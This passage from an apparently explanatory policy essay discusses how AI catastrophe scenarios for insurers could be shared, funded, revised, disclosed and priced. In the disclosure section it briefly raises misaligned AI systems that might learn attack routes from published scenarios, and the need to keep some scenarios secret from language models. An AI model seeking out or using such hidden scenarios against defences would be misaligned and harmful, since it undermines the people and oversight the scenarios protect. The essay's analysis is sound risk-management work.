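Some workshop participants wanted AI developers to produce at least the basic risk models, and outside evaluators to check and challenge them. This is much easier if both groups use the same elements in their models. Jackson and colleagues suggest sharing lists of attackers' steps and other elements that appear in many models. The ATT&CK catalogue is a good start for cyberattacks, but nothing like it exists for biological weapons, harmful manipulation or loss of control.

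Shared parts would make scenarios easier to update. Suppose ten scenarios include a step in which security staff fail to notice a break-in, and a new alarm cuts the probability of this failure from 70% to 35%. The maintainer changes one entry, and the estimated frequency of each scenario halves. But if the 35% is wrong, all ten estimates are wrong. A shared entry therefore needs more checking than a detail that appears in only one scenario, and competing teams should be free to reject it.

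A common format also means recording the same information about every scenario. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) say that an organisation's risk register should include the scope and assumptions, the method used to find each risk, and a history of changes.

The paper also suggests who should work on each open problem, which is a good idea but doesn't always narrow the choice much. For identifying events that have never happened, it lists developers' safety teams, people who run incident databases, security experts, foresight researchers, intergovernmental bodies and regulators. Each of these could easily wait for the others to act. To keep its scope manageable, the paper leaves out monitoring and review, the stage at which someone would have to update the scenarios.

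Jackson and colleagues are clearer about what an updater needs, but the workshop did not choose an organisation to do the updating either. The two papers share four authors, two of them from SaferAI, so they are not really independent evidence of what people in the field want.

### Why nobody wants to pay

A published scenario is a public good. One insurer can use it without leaving any less for the others, and the author can't easily charge people who have already read it. Suppose a scenario costs $5 million to write and estimate and is worth $200,000 to each of 90 large insurers. Together they would gain $18 million, but no single insurer would pay $5 million to gain $200,000, so each would prefer to wait for another to publish.

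An insurer could keep the scenario secret and use it to set better prices than its competitors, but then hospitals and regulators couldn't use it and outsiders couldn't correct it. Carpenter and colleagues think investment in writing scenarios probably lags well behind investment in underwriting AI risks, a service companies can sell.

Holding developers liable for harm wouldn't solve this. A blog post from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that liability mainly addresses risks that developers impose on others, and safety research has a separate public-good problem. A developer that fears lawsuits may study its own model more carefully, but it still has little reason to pay for a scenario that mostly helps its rivals.

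There are four obvious sources of money, and none is both independent and secure.

| Source | Independence | Durability |
|---|---|---|
| Government budget | Free of the industry but not of politicians | Good if a law requires the work, otherwise at risk every year |
| Levy on AI developers | Good if an outside body spends the money | Good while the law lasts |
| Levy on insurers | Fairly good, though insurers may want high estimates to justify prices or federal help | Good while the law lasts |
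| Philanthropy | Free of both, but donors may have strong views on AI | Poor, since many grants are short |

In theory, a government budget suits the work best because the whole public benefits. But the House and Senate at first approved extensions of the terrorism programme with different thresholds, even though a large industry wanted to keep it (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). An AI exercise without such industry support would be much easier to drop.

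Insurers have sometimes paid for public goods voluntarily. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives two examples. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and it still writes model safety codes. Car insurers paid for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959, whose crash tests have influenced car design for decades. Both bodies have lasted far longer than most government programmes.

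Insurers had a direct reason to support the proposals. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, explains that making one house fire-resistant also protects its neighbours, and that a company insuring most of the street benefits from both effects. An insurer that has excluded AI losses gains nothing when AI becomes safer. Insurers are therefore least likely to provide voluntary funding where they have already stopped covering AI losses.

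Trout proposes that AI companies insure each other through a mutual, a non-profit insurer owned by its customers. Their premiums could also pay for safety research, and no single company would control the board. This would give the work a steady income, but all the owners would want low premiums and little regulation, so they might agree that the total risk is small even if they disagreed about whose model is dangerous.

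A compulsory levy would be safer if the companies had no say in how the money was spent. The rate could also be tiny. At 0.01%, a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue would pay $5 million.

Philanthropy is most useful at the beginning, because a donor could pay for a two-year pilot long before Congress passed a law. The donor should probably not choose the scenarios, especially if it also pays for campaigns to regulate AI. Philanthropy also paid for part of *Dark Speculation*; Carpenter acknowledges research support from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund.

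Stopping and restarting the exercise would be wasteful, whoever funds it. Carpenter and his co-authors acknowledge that closing a scenario institute might cause irreversible losses, as experts leave and the money and equipment go elsewhere. Their model doesn't include these losses, and their rule for when to end work on a risk assumes that the agency can always resume it.

Suppose an institute costs $5 million a year and the government closes it for two years, saving $10 million. If hiring and training new staff and regaining the insurers' cooperation then costs $12 million, the closure has lost money, even if the institute would have produced nothing useful in those two years. A small permanent staff, funded for several years at a time, would be a cheap way to avoid this.

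### A calendar and an alarm

The Treasury's exercise runs on a fixed schedule, while most participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop preferred to revise models when new evidence appeared. They thought a schedule alone could leave models out of date when AI changes quickly and lead to unnecessary revisions when it doesn't.

If only events trigger revisions, somebody has to notice each event and admit that it matters, and a busy team can always decide that it doesn't. In a year like 2026, when a new model comes out every few weeks, events could also prompt constant revisions. With a fixed date, people at least have to check whether a revision is needed.

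The programme could set a numerical threshold for early revision. For example, the team could revise a scenario immediately if new evidence would change its expected loss by more than 25%. The cloud attack has an expected loss of $1 billion a year. If the provider installs better backups that halve the damage, that figure falls to $0.5 billion and the team revises the scenario immediately. If a new AI model raises the probability of one step from 70% to 75%, the expected loss rises by only about 7%, so the team records the change and deals with it at the yearly review. Several small changes could add up, so the threshold should apply to their total since the last revision.

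Insurers could not redo their calculations every month, because the Treasury's form already takes them tens of thousands of hours a year. A small team could revise the story and the frequency whenever necessary, and insurers could estimate the losses once a year, since those change more slowly.

The team would need good information about what has changed. Jackson and colleagues describe a system that records the evidence for each assumption and how confident people are in it. Maintainers would then check the assumptions against threat reports, incident databases and logs of how attackers use AI models. Developers hold those logs, so the programme would need a right to see at least a summary of them.

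Ziosi and colleagues point out that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which may reflect what attracted publicity rather than what was most likely or most harmful. CSIS recommends a federal AI incident database modelled on NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. According to Jackson and colleagues, that system began because companies hesitated to share data directly with regulators. CSIS considers the database the cheapest of its four recommendations and the one on which the others depend. It would also help here, because maintainers can't respond to unreported incidents.

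Every revision should come with a record of why the estimate changed. If the estimate for the cloud attack goes from $1 billion to $0.4 billion, readers need to know whether the provider improved its backups, the estimators changed their minds or somebody corrected an error. Only better backups would mean that the risk itself has fallen. The record would also help after a retraction like that of the central banks' climate damage estimate.

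The maintainer should retire a scenario when one of its assumptions fails for good or when it describes the same disaster as another scenario. A retired scenario should no longer count toward the total risk, but the maintainer should keep its text, the reason for retiring it and the condition that would bring it back. For example, if the cloud attack scenario is retired because of better backups, it should return if the provider cuts its backup budget. Repeating one old scenario unchanged each year would also let users compare results over time, which they cannot do with the Treasury's exercise.

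### What attackers could learn

A scenario that helps defenders may also give criminals a plan. Carpenter and his co-authors accept that malicious people might learn from the exercise or even run their own. They suggest keeping some scenarios private as a defence against misaligned AI systems, but this would make it harder to share and combine information.

Jackson and colleagues report support for tiered disclosure, in which the public would get the general findings and trusted technical bodies would see the detailed scenarios and numbers. Participants thought the structure of a risk model was often more useful to others than its exact values, and less sensitive. Some also wanted legal protection for people who report a dangerous scenario in good faith before a defence against it exists. Without that protection, a developer might keep quiet for fear that a court would treat its report as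 proof that it knew of the danger.

Insurers can estimate the losses from a disaster without knowing the steps that lead to it, as in the Ashburn exercise. An AI exercise could therefore publish how a disaster ends and keep those steps secret. Only the people estimating the disaster's frequency would need to see the steps, and they could be a dozen people with security clearance. The published ending would still give attackers some information, such as which eleven data centres in one suburb to target.

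Keeping scenarios secret from AI systems is harder. Language models are a cheap way to draft scenarios and update estimates, but a scenario kept secret from AI would have to be written and updated without them, or with only an isolated model that its maintainers trusted. Secret scenarios also have fewer readers to catch mistakes. Hiding the routes to a few especially dangerous disasters makes sense, but hiding everything would remove most of the reason for public funding.

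### Lessons from cyber insurance

The plan depends on insurers estimating losses well, and their experience with cyberattacks is not encouraging. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes an October 2012 meeting held by the US Department of Homeland Security. Officials and companies hoped that insurers would collect data on attacks, learn which defences worked and give discounts to customers who used them.

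This mostly didn't happen. Many attacks went unreported, and attackers changed their methods, so past data were a poor guide to future attacks. Insurers relied on questionnaires that could establish whether a company encrypted its data but not whether it did so properly. Most insurers ended up basing prices on a customer's revenue and industry, which gave customers little reason to improve their security. In 2019 and 2020, a wave of ransomware claims took insurers by surprise. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same with AI, where data are scarcer and systems are harder to assess.

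Trout, who works for a start-up that insures AI, is more optimistic. Cyber insurers now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require certain defences, such as two-factor authentication. Trout adds that cyber insurance is profitable, so insurers must be getting the total risk roughly right even if they misjudge individual customers.

Much of this dispute is about whether insurance makes companies safer, but the proposed exercise doesn't depend on that. An insurer that can't tell a careful hospital from a careless one may still know how much each would lose in a nine-day outage. Ransomware surprised insurers mainly because they failed to predict how many attacks there would be. Their record on cyber risk is therefore a better reason to get frequency estimates from someone else than to exclude insurers from the exercise.

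Trout's best counterexample is nuclear power. By the 1970s, insurers estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report estimated one per 20,000. For 100 reactors, that means an incident every four years rather than every 200. The insurers were roughly right. This is impressive, but it is one case, and those insurers had money at stake, whereas an insurer answering a data call loses nothing by giving a bad answer.

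AI also creates a problem that the terrorism exercise doesn't have. CSIS says insurers can't see which AI models their customers use or for what. An insurer knows which of the buildings it covers are in Ashburn, but if a widely used AI model failed, the insurer might not know which customers depended on that model. The exercise could push insurers to start asking customers about their AI use, but until insurers had that information, the totals for the first few years would be largely guesswork.

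### Losses too big to insure

CSIS cites an assessment that uses nine standard criteria for whether a risk is insurable. Generative AI clearly fails three of them: the largest possible loss, the frequency of losses, and equal information between insurer and customer. Schwarcz and Wolff think that some AI disasters, such as the elimination of huge numbers of jobs, can't be insured. Less extreme ones could still hit thousands of customers at once, because many companies rely on the same few models.

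Carpenter and colleagues concede that AI catastrophes might be global and set each other off, and that critics may fairly wonder whether an exercise on that scale would still resemble the Treasury's. They reply that a bioweapon or a cyberattack would cause kinds of damage that insurers already deal with, whether or not AI was involved. They also point out that people thought terrorism was uninsurable in the autumn of 2001, but terrorism insurance is now a thriving industry.

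The first reply is good for disasters of moderate size. The second is weaker, because terrorism became insurable after the government agreed to pay most of the extreme losses, up to a limit of $100 billion a year. Trout cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States about $16 trillion, which is 160 times that limit. Insurers could help estimate part of the damage from an AI-designed virus, such as losses from cancelled events. Public health agencies and economists would have to estimate most of the rest.

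Investors might take on some risks that insurers won't. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes catastrophe bonds for AI. Investors put money aside and receive regular payments from the developer, but can lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Writing such a contract requires a precise description of the disaster, which a standard scenario could provide. The price would also indicate how likely investors think the disaster is. If they would lose everything in a disaster and accept an extra 5% a year for the risk, they presumably think its yearly probability is below 5%. Such an estimate would be useful for a disaster that might happen once in 50 years, but much less useful for one that might happen once in 5,000.

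### When insurers refuse to cover AI

Insurers are already seeking to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. According to CSIS, The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests for such exclusions. More than 60 insurers filed these requests during the year. Some specialist companies offer AI cover, but with limits of only $25 million to $50 million per customer.

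This would distort an exercise that counts insured losses. If new exclusions removed 80% of a $10 billion loss, the total would fall to $2 billion even though the damage was the same. The agency could tell insurers to ignore their AI exclusions, as the Treasury did with infrastructure exclusions in the Ashburn scenario. That would correct the total for a while, but insurers that no longer cover AI have little reason to keep learning about it.

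The exercise could also worsen insurers' retreat from AI risks. Trout strongly favours scenario exercises because they turn dangers nobody has thought of into ones that insurers can work with, but also warns that insurers who learn about catastrophic AI risks will write new exclusions. The terrorism programme prevents this by requiring insurers to offer cover and by sharing their extreme losses, but nothing similar exists for AI.

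Governments might also overreact. A headline that an AI attack would cost $500 billion could lead to a ban even if the scenario's writers expected such an attack only once in 100,000 years. Carpenter and colleagues' answer is the discipline of underwriting, which works only if somebody estimates the frequency. Beside the loss in each scenario, the agency could publish a range for its frequency and the loss that would remain after the most promising safeguard. If tested backups would cut the damage from $500 billion to $50 billion, requiring them makes more sense than banning the AI model.

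It is harder to stop insurers from overreacting, because refusing to cover a frightening risk is often sensible for them. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a layered federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses, like the one for nuclear accidents. That would give insurers a reason to stay in the market and provide the exercise with the kind of subsidy that has kept the Treasury's exercise going. It would also leave taxpayers with part of the risk from AI companies' products, so Congress would need decent loss estimates before agreeing to it. A small exercise, funded by a donor or added to the existing terrorism data call, could produce the first estimates.
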